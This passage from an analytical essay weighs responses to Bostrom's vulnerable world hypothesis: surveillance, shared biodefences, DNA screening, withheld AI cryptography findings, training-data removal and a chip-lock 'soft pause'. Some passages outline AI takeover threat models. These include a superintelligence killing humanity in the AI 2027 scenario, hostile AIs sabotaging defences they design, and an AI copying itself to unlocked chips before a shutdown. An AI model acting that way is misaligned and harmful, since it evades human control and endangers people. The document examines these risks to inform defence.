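| Share of plotters intercepted | Growth in the number of plotters that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times as many |
| 50% | Twice as many |
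| 90% | 10 times as many |
| 99% | 100 times as many |

Ćirković's argument is therefore most worrying for a partly built surveillance system that angers many people and catches few plotters. A country that moved towards the Panopticon gradually would pass through that stage and might stay there for years.

A finished Panopticon would also be vulnerable to insiders. Ye does her damage from inside a military base, using equipment the state gave her. If repression embitters an engineer who maintains the surveillance software, the chance of intercepting that engineer may be far below 99 per cent.

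Ćirković presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's policies, not criticisms of them. He wants governments to resist totalitarian movements and help people leave them. He hopes that people radicalized by oppression will be easier to win back, because their anger may have begun as a moral objection. He also grants that if humanity is unlucky, something like the Panopticon could prove necessary.

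### A libertarian who takes the argument seriously

Libertarians have more reason than most people to dislike Bostrom's remedies, but the philosopher Michael Huemer takes the argument for them seriously. In *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer (2020) writes that until recently he didn't know of any very strong argument against libertarianism, but he now thinks at least one is "hard to answer". The title is partly a joke, since the argument is for "a pretty intrusive state" and he sees no interesting case for concentration camps or for banning criticism of the government. He asks his readers whether they can find a good response.

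Huemer begins from the importance of existential risk. In a passage that a reader quotes in *Mike Huemer on The Case for Tyranny* (Leong, 2020), an online discussion of his essay, he predicts that humanity will ignore dangers that do not appear imminent until one of them kills everybody, because by the time it looks imminent nobody will be able to stop it. He describes this as a problem with freedom in an advanced society. Before turning to surveillance of everyone, he considers "targeted restrictions", which he calls the most natural thought.

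Six years later, he was still defending anarcho-capitalism, the view that private firms could replace the state. In July 2026 his newsletter, Fake Noûs, carried essays on how a society without a government could keep order and avoid conquest by foreign governments. A black ball would be harder for such a society to deal with than an invading army. An army is visible, and its commanders usually want to survive, so defenders can prepare for it and deter it. A person in the apocalyptic residual might live on another continent and not care about surviving. Everyone would benefit from stopping that person, but few individual customers would have a reason to pay a security firm to do it.

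Huemer's essay is evidence that the hypothesis can appeal to people who dislike strong government. He is a committed opponent of the state, but he finds the danger convincing and hopes that somebody will discover another solution.

### Denying the diagnosis

The objections about fallible health bodies, permanent rulers, state weapons and radicalized citizens concern the harm that Bostrom's remedies could do. They do not refute his hypothesis, because if somebody discovers a cheap way to kill a billion people, it will remain cheap however badly governments behave. Even proof that world government would end in disaster would not refute the hypothesis, which does not imply that civilization will be safe once it leaves the semi-anarchic default condition.

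Tabarrok comes closer to disputing the diagnosis itself. He assumes that every black ball has at least one antidote somewhere in the urn, and that a civilization with all possible technologies would be safe. On these assumptions, the only danger is drawing a black ball before its antidote, so he argues that people should draw many balls at once to make the two more likely to arrive together. If an urn holds only one black ball and its antidote, drawing them one at a time gives a 50 per cent chance of getting the black ball first, and drawing both together removes that risk.

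The benefit is much smaller when the urn holds more balls. If people draw 100 balls ten at a time, the chance that the weapon and its antidote come out in the same handful is 9/99, or about 9 per cent. The chance that the weapon comes first therefore falls only from 50 to about 45 per cent.

Tabarrok's argument about speed is more promising. If an antidote would normally arrive ten years after the weapon, doubling the pace of research might cut the wait to five. In the earlier example of 30,000 people who could each end civilization, this would lower the risk during the wait from about 26 to 14 per cent. But faster research could also spread the weapon to more people and produce other black balls sooner.

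One of Tabarrok's readers pointed out that discovering an antidote doesn't mean everybody has it, which is a problem for both arguments. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while a defence may have to work everywhere all the time. Tabarrok replied that he would count something as an antidote only if it was powerful and cheap enough to counter the weapon when both appeared together. This definition answers the objection but makes his assumption that every black ball has an antidote much harder to believe.

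He doesn't claim that the historical record can settle the matter. He estimates that humanity has made between 220 million and a billion inventions and discoveries without destroying itself. Taking the higher figure, he calculates that humanity would have been more likely than not to survive this long even if every 100,000 inventions had carried a risk of up to 0.007 per cent. He estimates that people could be making 3 billion inventions a year two centuries from now, and at that rate of risk humanity would have about a 12 per cent chance of surviving a single year. The record so far is also consistent with a far lower risk, or none.

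To deny the hypothesis confidently, someone would need a theory of why no invention could make destruction so much easier than protection. Tabarrok suggests, as an example, that any energy source cheap and powerful enough to destroy civilization might also be good enough to build a far more resilient one. He doesn't claim this is true, and it would fit bombs better than diseases, because a virus multiplies using its victims' cells and an attacker has to supply hardly any energy.

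Buterin doesn't offer such a theory either. Where defence is hard, he expects a war of all against all, followed eventually by "rule by the strongest". His case against central control therefore depends on whether people can make defence easier before a black ball arrives.

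## Whether widely shared defences could do the job instead

Mass surveillance would protect people from a dangerous technology by stopping attackers, but people could also survive if most attacks failed. Buterin would leave the semi-anarchic default condition, with its limited policing and rival states, largely as it is, and change the buildings, medicine and software that people rely on to make attacks fail. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he describes this as armouring the sheep instead of hunting down all the wolves.

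He takes the idea partly from geography. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that mountains had protected Switzerland in several eras, including the Second World War, when the Nazis surrounded it for about four years. He also cited the historian Sarah Paine's theory that island powers tend to be freer and more interested in trade than powers on open plains, where people either conquer their neighbours or submit to them. He wants technology to make the whole world harder to invade.

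### What Bostrom and Buterin share

Bostrom had already set out the principle of differential technological development in 2002. Even if people will eventually invent everything they can, he argues, the order matters. If a defence can't arrive before the weapon it counters, shortening the gap between them still leaves less time for somebody to use the weapon. He would speed up work on monitoring disease outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programmes. He would also want researchers to consider carefully before improving DNA synthesis machines, and to avoid any form of geoengineering that would let one person drastically alter the climate.

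Speeding up only the good inventions isn't always possible. Bostrom's more realistic version of his urn has strings between some of the balls, so that pulling one out drags others along. Better tools for designing gene therapies, for instance, could bring better tools for designing viruses.

Suppose a new weapon creates a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe every year until a good defence exists. Civilization then has a 55 per cent chance of surviving a 30-year wait (0.98³⁰) and an 82 per cent chance of surviving a 10-year one. If no good defence is possible, its chance of surviving a century is only 13 per cent, however fast the research goes.

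Bostrom and Buterin differ on that last possibility. Bostrom says the principle offers no solution on its own if destruction keeps the advantage "even at technological maturity", when people have developed nearly every technology that is possible. Buterin told 80,000 Hours it was very plausible that technology would eventually leave defence in a fairly reasonable position, though he agreed that getting there could be rocky. Nobody can check this yet, and the answer may differ between bombs, viruses and software.

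They also differ in emphasis. Bostrom's principle includes slowing dangerous technologies, whereas Buterin's first essay on d/acc said little about slowing anything. Buterin found one criticism especially compelling. People who work on AI safety told him that his defences might be fine if strong AI were fifty years away, but that it might be only three years away. This led him to consider legal liability and an emergency brake on AI hardware.

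Gabe and Shimi (2026) raise a broader objection in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*. They argue that people find the destructive uses of a new technology sooner than the constructive ones because destroying is much easier than building. A house does take months to build and minutes to burn down, but a defender can protect it with a working sprinkler and doesn't have to rebuild it faster than an arsonist can burn it. Whether a comparable defence is possible depends on the weapon.

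### The pandemic of 2042

Buterin illustrates his alternative with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Monitoring of wastewater and social media has helped to stop two earlier outbreaks. This time, prediction markets give a 60 per cent chance of at least 10,000 cases. Scientists identified the virus's genetic sequence the day before, and people can already update their pocket air testers to detect it. Any modern medical facility should be able to make a vaccine from open-source instructions within weeks.

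At first, most people do nothing and rely on the filters and ventilation in their buildings. As the outbreak goes on, about 60 per cent wear a mask if the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Two months later the virus is gone. In simulations, the same virus twenty years earlier might have been five times worse than Covid.

Buterin doesn't give the numbers behind this, but a hypothetical example shows what it requires. An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose the average starts at 3 and air filtering halves it to 1.5, so the outbreak still grows. If 60 per cent of people then cut their own transmission by 60 per cent, the average falls by a further 36 per cent (0.6 × 0.6), to 0.96, and the outbreak shrinks.

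A virus that each infected person would otherwise pass to 10 others on average still spreads after the same measures, because the average falls only to 3.2. If the careful people also became 60 per cent less likely to catch either virus, the average would be about 0.74 for the less contagious virus and 2.5 for the more contagious one, which would still spread.

The virus would not disappear in two months if each infected person infected an average of 0.96 others. If 10,000 people had just caught it, it would eventually infect another 240,000. With five days between one infection and the next, new cases would take nearly three months to halve. For new cases to fall from 10,000 to one within two months, the average would have to be about 0.46. The defences in Buterin's scenario would therefore have to bring the average well below one, or the vaccine would have to stop the remaining spread.

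Defences that fail to stop an outbreak can still slow it. If each case infects 10 other people on average, an outbreak grows from 100 new cases to 100 million in about 30 days. If defences cut that average to 3.2, the same growth takes about 60 days. The extra month might be enough to start vaccinating people. Without a vaccine or a change in behaviour, though, even at 3.2 the virus would eventually infect about 95 per cent of the population.

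### How strong the defences would have to be

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin imagined a worst-case "super plague" that kills 45 per cent of the people it infects, each of whom infects 18 others. He thought air filtering might plausibly reduce that number to nine or fewer.

A year later, in *My response to AI 2027*, he suggested that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4. Rapid testing, by telling people immediately that they were infected, might cut it by another factor of 3, and a general boost to the immune system in the airways might cut it by a further factor of 1.5. Together these make an 18-fold reduction, and he gives a range of 10 to 20. All three factors are his rough estimates.

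Whether the super plague devastates civilization depends on the difference between 10 and 20. The table assumes that people mix evenly, that nobody is immune at the start, and that no vaccine arrives in time.

| Reduction in transmission | People infected by each case | Share of humanity infected | Share of humanity killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | Nearly 100% | 45% |
| 2-fold | 9 | Nearly 100% | 45% |
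| 10-fold | 1.8 | 73% | 33% |
| 15-fold | 1.2 | 31% | 14% |
| 20-fold | 0.9 | The outbreak dies out | Close to zero |

A twofold reduction saves almost nobody in the end, and a tenfold one still leaves deaths at more than double Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity. Deaths drop below that threshold only with a reduction of around 15-fold. A country that installed only half the necessary defences would get much less than half the benefit.

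It will be hard for air filters to provide their share of the reduction because they work only where people install them. Buterin suggests that filtering could clear a typical particle from a room in a minute instead of an hour. But if half of transmission took place in rooms without filters, even perfect filters elsewhere could only halve the total. For a fourfold reduction, filters would have to cover at least three-quarters of transmission, including much of the transmission in homes, buses and crowded bars.

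Early detection may achieve more with less effort. Buterin thinks better analysis of public posts about symptoms might have revealed Covid a month sooner. If each case infects three people every five days, a month is six rounds of infection, so an outbreak caught a month earlier is 3⁶, or 729, times smaller. But unfamiliar viruses are harder for laboratories to detect. The common PCR test copies a genetic sequence that scientists already know, so it would miss a completely new virus. A modified version of Covid would be much easier to detect in wastewater than a virus invented from scratch.

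Buterin acknowledges that his arguments about biology don't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones. He thinks people could defend themselves against both, and that neither could kill everybody suddenly. Most of what he proposes for indoor air wouldn't protect against mirror bacteria that lived in soil and infected plants as well as people.

### Whether software can become safe

Buterin argues in *My response to AI 2027* that software will eventually favour the defender heavily, whereas many security professionals think that attackers will always find a way into computers. He reasons that if everyone has AI that is good at finding bugs, developers can run it before they release a program, leaving attackers no bugs to find. He cites a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, but this is thin support for a prediction about the whole field, since it covers programs written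 with the best security methods and comes from a survey by an AI research tool.

The developer also has to be extremely thorough. Suppose a program starts with 100 serious bugs and the developer has a 99 per cent chance of finding each one, so that one remains on average. An attacker with a 50 per cent chance of finding each remaining bug would then have about a 39 per cent chance of getting in. Formal verification, which means mathematically proving that code meets its specification, could do better because it can rule out whole classes of error. Buterin concedes that bugs will persist where people cannot say exactly what they want a program to do, but he doesn't think this applies to keeping intruders out of a critical system.

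His prediction is about where software will end up. In the short term, he expects a superintelligent bug finder to discover many weaknesses if only attackers have it. Organisations were still adding new risks in late 2026. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is becoming part of the core functioning of US critical infrastructure faster than people are learning to safeguard it.

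### Whether strong defences can make up for weak ones

The computer scientist Wei Dai replied to Buterin's first essay that AI probably favours attackers overall, because it would speed up research in every direction, and a decisive advantage for attackers in even one could be enough to cause extinction. Wiblin put this to Buterin in the 80,000 Hours interview. Buterin answered that strong defence in some fields can compensate for weak defence in others. Cannons made castles obsolete, but he doesn't think it's clear that warfare as a whole favours attackers more now than it did 1,000 years ago.

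His answer works when an attack has to get past several defences in turn, because one strong defence then makes up for weak ones. An attacker might have to hack into a laboratory to steal the design of a virus, make the virus, and then spread it through buildings with well-filtered air. If the chances of success at these steps are 90, 50 and 1 per cent, the whole attack has less than a 0.5 per cent chance of succeeding.

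But an attacker who can choose between separate routes will take the least defended one. Secure software won't stop a biological virus whose recipe is already public, and clean air won't stop a bomb. In "moderately easy bio-doom", where a single release is enough to kill billions, the only defences that matter are those that stop people from making that particular agent or stop it from spreading.

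Shared defences nevertheless have a big advantage over policing. The police have to catch each plotter separately, so even a system with a 99.99 per cent chance of catching each of 8,000 plotters has less than an even chance of stopping them all. Buildings that prevent a virus from spreading work against everyone who releases it, however many attackers there are. Each release would still infect people nearby, but none would start a pandemic.

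The danger then depends less on the number of attackers than on the number of different weapons. If people discovered 20 kinds of weapon, and the shared defences had an independent 95 per cent chance of coping with each, the chance that at least one would get through would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. This calculation illustrates Dai's objection, which Buterin's reply doesn't resolve.

*My response to AI 2027* also gives reasons to think that a weak defence in one field can undermine a strong one elsewhere. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, a superintelligent AI kills most of humanity with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin replies that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by then, the second strongest can install lamps, sensors and filters in people's buildings. But he says these defences work only if the hostile AI doesn't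 control the local authorities that run physical security, can't hack everybody's defences at once, and hasn't persuaded people that they don't need any.

A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* objects that the second-strongest AI might not be on humanity's side. In the AI 2027 scenario, all the best AIs belong to one coalition, and they would also design the defences. They could fail to build any device that threatened their plans, or build it badly. Having more companies might not help, since they would all train their systems with similar methods and data. For Buterin's defences to work against a hostile AI, people need some capable systems that don't share its goals.

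He points out that the defences need not defeat such an AI completely. If an attack had a high chance of at least partly failing, an AI that already held a powerful position might decide not to risk it. The same risk could also deter a government from a first strike. It wouldn't deter the apocalyptic residual, so the defences have to work when its members attack.

Easy nukes would be even harder to defend against. Bostrom suspects that protective technology against nuclear weapons may be impossible. Buterin's best answer is to reduce the deaths that follow an explosion. He told 80,000 Hours that most deaths in a serious nuclear war would come from broken supply chains, and that he would like every village to be able to produce its own electricity and much more of its own food. If 300 bombs killed 300 million people directly and 900 million through famine, the total of 1.2 billion would reach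 Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Halving the famine deaths would reduce the total to 750 million, though the economic collapse might still count as devastation.

### Why people buy too little protection

Fire safety is the closest existing model for a defence of this kind. Nielsen reports that the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on it as of 2014. That is roughly $940 per person, nearly seven times the $140 a year that Bostrom mentions for the Panopticon, so defences that respect people's freedom may cost more than surveillance.

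Nielsen suggests that people might be willing to pay for such defences if biological disasters became common or severe enough. The researcher Carl Shulman points out that high-security laboratory space costs only a few times as much as ordinary property in San Francisco. Nielsen takes this as a sign that a rich society could secure its buildings. Hannu Rajaniemi of the company Red Queen Bio suggests a more speculative defence, a wearable device that detects a threat and adjusts the wearer's immune system in real time.

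The comparison with fire has a serious weakness. Cities learned to write fire codes from many fires, each of which left most of the country intact. A society could not learn this way from a weapon that could destroy it in one successful attack.

Markets will provide some safety on their own. According to Nielsen, they do this well when customers suffer the harm themselves and can quickly see who caused it. An airline whose planes crash loses customers, and deaths per passenger have fallen about 50-fold in 50 years. Markets do badly when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos and cigarettes, or falls on other people, as with air pollution. Most of the harm from a pandemic falls on other people, and customers can't tell which ventilation system prevented one.

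Suppose an air filter costs an employer $100 a year per worker. It saves the employer $60 in sick leave and saves $90 for the people the worker would have infected. The filter is worth $150 to society, but the employer would lose $40 by buying it. If employers across a country face the same choice, most buildings will go without filters, even though nearly everybody would be better off with them.

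Governments could pay instead, and the first steps would be cheap. Buterin told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that many useful measures would require no authoritarianism and "maybe at most $5 billion of government money", yet nobody was carrying them out. He blamed exhaustion after the lockdowns, when people wanted to stop thinking about disease. People also judge scale poorly. Buterin cites a well-known study in which people offered about $80 to save birds, whether there were 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 of them. Voters who reason this way will spend about as much to prevent a disaster that kills thousands as one that kills billions.

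He suggests two ways to raise the money without a central planner. One is to make equipment owners liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give every hospital and power company a reason to secure its computers. But a company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is much too weak when the possible harm is a billion deaths.

The other is quadratic funding, in which a central pot tops up small donations. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give $1 each, it receives $10,000, but if one person gives $100, it receives $100. The formula favours projects that help many people a little, such as those that clean the air. Buterin admits that in practice it tends to become a popularity contest, and obscure but essential work gets nothing. In his newer scheme, deep funding, jurors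 judge which of two projects contributed more to a third, and AI models extend their answers to thousands of other comparisons.

### The case for resilience

Many people who don't support d/acc also worry about underinvestment. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI and argue that it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, neither aligning the models nor keeping them away from dangerous people can be enough, because someone who wants to do harm will eventually get one.

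Whether resilience is still neglected depends on what one compares it with. In *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, Woollaston (2026) reports that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500 per cent in a year and that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to help society withstand the effects of AI. That is a large sum for a charity, but it is about what the United States spent on fire safety each month in 2014.

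The main constraint may be slow adoption rather than money. Kapoor and colleagues argue that people and organisations change more slowly than AI improves, and that this will limit how fast AI transforms society. The same slowness limits how fast society can protect itself. An attacker can act without anyone's agreement, but these defences depend on a health service approving a new vaccine, landlords installing filters and a city agreeing to test its sewage.

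Defences that need no decision in an emergency have an advantage. An air filter that is already running works against an airborne virus from the first day of an outbreak, even if nobody has identified the virus. A vaccine programme, however fast, starts only after somebody has noticed the virus, and by then the virus could have spread around the world.

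## Controls that stop short of mass surveillance

Air filters protect people after somebody has released a virus. Bostrom and Buterin would both accept some controls that make a release less likely without monitoring everybody. Bostrom writes that targeted measures can partly protect against a limited set of black balls. Buterin rejects the Panopticon but would consider a switch that could turn off most of the world's AI hardware. These controls monitor or withhold one thing an attacker needs, such as a piece of DNA, a mathematical result or a computer chip. They fail when the attacker can do without it or get it elsewhere, and they give power to whoever decides who may have it.

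### Watching the supply of DNA

Bostrom suggests having a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. He also suggests background checks and monitoring for staff in some kinds of biological laboratory, licences to discourage amateur biohacking, and limits on who can get certain advanced instruments and information. These measures are aimed at Type-1 vulnerabilities, and most people would never notice them because they never order DNA.

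Even imperfect background checks could help while few people have the necessary skills. Righetti's central estimate was a 36 per cent chance of a catastrophe within 50 years if 30,000 people could each cause one. Checks that kept out half the would-be attackers would lower that chance to about 20 per cent. They would be less effective against someone who became dangerous after years in the job, like the anthrax researcher whom the FBI suspected of the 2001 letter attacks.

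American rules on DNA orders were unsettled in 2025. A White House framework from the previous year required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen their orders and customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. A condition on federal funding also doesn't cover private buyers. Even if 19 out of 20 suppliers screened their orders, an attacker could buy from the one that didn't.

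Screening software mainly flags DNA sequences that resemble known dangers. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that the software often missed the DNA coding for them. After an update, it still missed about 3 per cent of the redesigned versions most likely to work. A completely new pathogen, which could be the black ball, might not resemble any known danger.

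The list itself is also a risk, because an attacker could use a full catalogue of dangerous sequences, and customers don't want outsiders to read their unpublished designs. SecureDNA, a non-profit foundation, deals with both problems by encrypting the check. Its software cuts an order into short pieces and disguises each one before sending it out. Several servers, each holding part of a secret key, then transform the pieces so that a database can compare them with a similarly disguised list of hazards. The supplier learns whether the order matched a hazard, but the servers cannot read the order and the supplier never sees the list.

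Encryption makes screening easier to accept but does not force anyone to screen. A laboratory with its own synthesis machine could skip the check unless the manufacturer had built it into the machine, which explains why Bostrom also wants to restrict the machines.

### Keeping a dangerous discovery secret

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also reported the weaknesses to the American government, which urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The weaknesses do not affect the American standards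 for those methods.

Criminals could exploit such weaknesses for profit and governments for espionage, so the danger would not depend on the apocalyptic residual. Nobody has shown that the danger comes near Bostrom's threshold, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. But the case is a real test of whether people can contain a dangerous discovery.

In the story of easy nukes, Szilard could not warn other physicists without spreading the secret. Anthropic and OpenAI partly avoided this dilemma because a defence already existed. They could tell a bank to change its encryption without telling it how to break the old encryption. Szilard had no such defence to recommend, since no one could replace all the world's glass and metal with something safer.

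Other researchers still learned from the announcement that the weaknesses exist and that AI can find them, so they know a search is worth the effort. Two companies have already made such discoveries independently, which suggests that a third could.

Suppose ten other teams could find the weaknesses, and each has a 5 per cent chance of finding them in any seven-month period. The chance that at least one succeeds in the first period is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Over five periods, or almost three years, it is about 92 per cent. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, about seven months after the announcement. Secrecy might last that long, but an organisation that took three years to move would probably be too late.

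The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser thinks people should be careful about disclosure but should not slow the research itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Less research would also give cryptographers less reason to trust the replacements, because they trust a method when many people have tried and failed to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

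Her distinction suits cryptography better than easy nukes. Finding an attack on a cipher helps defenders because they can switch to another cipher. If a discovery helps only attackers and no defence is possible, searching for it early makes the danger arrive sooner. The case for continuing research therefore depends on how likely it is to produce a defence.

Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar line between publishing and withholding. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk. By December, people were relying on the cryptography in question, and Anthropic withheld the details.

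#### Who decides what stays secret

Much of the decision was made out of public view. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the laboratories to pause this line of work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results. The National Security Agency (NSA) also examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knew, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but calls it sensible and proactive.

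VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff for this job. But the NSA also breaks codes for intelligence, so it could benefit from a weakness that everybody else needs to repair. In this case it warned the public sooner than even the companies had expected. If it had decided to keep quiet, outsiders would have found that decision much harder to discover or challenge.

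### Removing knowledge from an AI model

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried a different way of withholding information in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before publishing the model's weights, the numerical values needed to run or modify it.

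| Model | Share of tasks solved on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the earlier model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts roughly doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But it still scored 47.7 percentage points higher than K3, compared with 57.2 points higher without the cuts. Moonshot therefore prevented only about a sixth of the increase.

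One likely reason is that a model can learn much of what it needs for hacking from ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training, including a lot of coding practice. Removing material from the new training would also not remove what K3 had already learned. This fits Nielsen's argument that deep understanding serves both good and harmful ends.

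Britain's AI Security Institute later tested the released model on simulated computer networks. The institute reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the model did about as well on three of them as a closed model Anthropic had released in June, although neither completed the hardest. It was the first open model to reach that level. The institute had estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking.

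That delay is useful if defenders use the closed models to repair software in the meantime. Afterwards, nobody can control who uses the model, because Moonshot cannot recall copies that people have downloaded or stop them from training it further. An attacker who found the model's hacking skills inadequate could also use DeepSeek's model, which scored higher on Moonshot's own test. Removing data might work better for a narrow subject, such as a particular family of viruses, but the Evo 2 case suggests that someone with the missing data could restore the knowledge.

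### Monitoring with limits built in

Restricting information and materials cannot stop an attack that needs only common materials and public instructions. Preventing such an attack would require some form of monitoring, and Bostrom and Nielsen both ask whether the designers of a monitoring system could limit how people use it.

Bostrom hopes that "structured transparency", which divides control and limits what each official sees, can produce a surveillance system that does its official job very well and is somewhat resistant to misuse. Encrypted DNA screening already does something similar on a small scale by revealing one fact about an order and little else.

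Choosing how many parties must agree is difficult. Suppose five keyholders control access to a system. Each has an independent 10 per cent chance of agreeing to an abuse, and a 10 per cent chance of failing to respond in a real emergency.

| Keyholders who must agree | Chance that enough agree to an abuse | Chance that too few respond in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
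| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of the five key holders to agree looks like a good compromise only because the calculation treats them as independent, and splitting the key can't ensure that they are. If one government appointed all five, a single change of government could corrupt them together, and the risk of abuse could return to 10 per cent or more.

Nielsen proposes a more ambitious aim, "provably beneficial surveillance". It would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people have today, including many kinds of privacy and the freedom to develop most science and technology. "Provably" means with very strong guarantees, including mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards where proof is impossible, as with how officials will behave.

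Part of Nielsen's evidence is that Apple, Google, Microsoft and the NSA hold extraordinary amounts of information about people, yet seem to have done individuals much less harm than secret police such as the Stasi. Apple has far more information about Nielsen than the Stasi had about most East Germans. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Apple doesn't run prisons or need to suppress political opponents. A government that does both could do far more harm with the same records.

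Nielsen also points out that the designers of past surveillance systems rarely tried obvious protections such as substantial outside oversight, dividing the work among organisations with different motives, or effective competition. The messaging service Signal is an example of what designers can do when they put users first. But Signal protects people mainly by collecting very little about them, and a system for catching plotters has to collect some information about people.

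Nielsen prefers beneficial surveillance to provably safe AI partly because surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computing is. Somebody can always build an unsafe AI alongside a safe one, but a single surveillance system could watch for anyone who tries. But if surveillance is naturally a monopoly, competition will be difficult to maintain and may not restrain it. Nielsen leaves the design for later work, and Bostrom gives principles for structured transparency but not a full design, so nobody can yet test whether either proposal would work.

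One way to limit surveillance is to monitor the danger instead of the people. In Buterin's imagined pandemic of 2042, thousands of volunteers share readings from air testers. Zero-knowledge proofs and differential privacy, which adds random noise to data so that nobody can pick out one person, make the readings hard to misuse. Volunteers can have their own AI assistants check that these protections work. A sensor can detect a virus in a room without identifying the people there or recording what they say. This helps to stop an outbreak after a release, but it wouldn't reveal somebody preparing a release in a sealed laboratory.

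Limits may also weaken over time. Bostrom considers it possible that society will drift towards total transparency without any great shock, because collecting and analysing information becomes easier. Eventually "just one more turn of the screw" would produce the Panopticon. A limited system could speed up this drift by providing the cameras and databases, or slow it by setting a standard that later systems had to meet.

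### Liability before a switch

If dangerous AI were close, Buterin would first try liability, letting people sue whoever caused the harm. He objects that most regulation is "overfitted to the present-day situation". His example is SB-1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for models costing more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. Developers were also starting to spend more of their computing power on running models, which a threshold based on training costs would miss.

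Liability doesn't require a definition of a dangerous model. It could apply equally to an AI company, a virology laboratory and a chemical plant, so it is the remedy most like a general test.

Buterin would prefer to put liability for harm caused by AI mainly on users, because they decide what an AI does. This would encourage companies to build tools that people control, which he compares to "mecha suits for the human mind", instead of machines that act alone. Many users couldn't pay for a large disaster, and some would be anonymous, so he would also consider holding developers and the companies that offer AI as a service liable.

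If a catastrophe on Bostrom's scale killed 1.2 billion people and a court valued each life at $1 million, the damages would be $1,200 trillion. A company worth $500 billion could pay about 0.04 per cent of that. Liability would still give the company a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, and some of those precautions might prevent larger ones. It wouldn't deter the apocalyptic residual, and Buterin accepts that it doesn't apply to militaries.

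### The soft pause

If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to impose a "soft pause", cutting the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment to give people time to prepare. He thinks a year of wartime effort could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

A simpler control would require owners to register their AI hardware and prove where it is. In a more advanced version, manufacturers would put a secure component in every industrial AI chip. The chip would run only if it received a digital signature each week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them unconnected to any military. Any of the three could stop the chips by refusing to sign.

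The signatures would be the same for every chip, so the signers could not keep one company's machines running while stopping another's. Buterin sees this as protection against exemptions for armies and their favoured suppliers. Ordinary laptops and phones would not have this lock. He thinks the nuisance of going online every week for a signature would discourage extending the scheme to them.

The soft pause is aimed at loss of control and the AI race, the second of which is a Type-2a danger. A developer who fears being overtaken has less reason to hurry when everybody stops at once. The pause might also delay some misuse, but an attacker with a downloaded model and a few consumer machines could carry on.

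#### How much time it would buy

The lock would work only on chips that had it. Suppose every new industrial chip carried one from now on, the world's stock of AI computing power doubled each year, and nobody scrapped any old chips. Unlocked chips would still make up 10 per cent of the stock after about 3.3 years, and 1 per cent after about 6.6. If dangerous AI were five years away, the scheme could be ready in time to cut available computing power by 90 per cent, but not by 99 per cent.

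Better software would also gradually weaken a pause. If the computing power needed for the same work fell to a third each year, developers would make up for a 90 per cent cut in about 2.1 years and a 99 per cent cut in about 4.2. That is roughly long enough for the pause Buterin wants. He admits that both liability and the switch are temporary, and estimates that a laptop will probably be able to do what takes a supercomputer today in five years' time.

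The switch would be too slow for some emergencies, because a chip that had just received its signatures could keep running for another week. A dangerous AI might use that week to copy itself to unlocked machines, so the signers would have to act on early warnings, when the evidence was still ambiguous.

#### Who could turn it off by mistake

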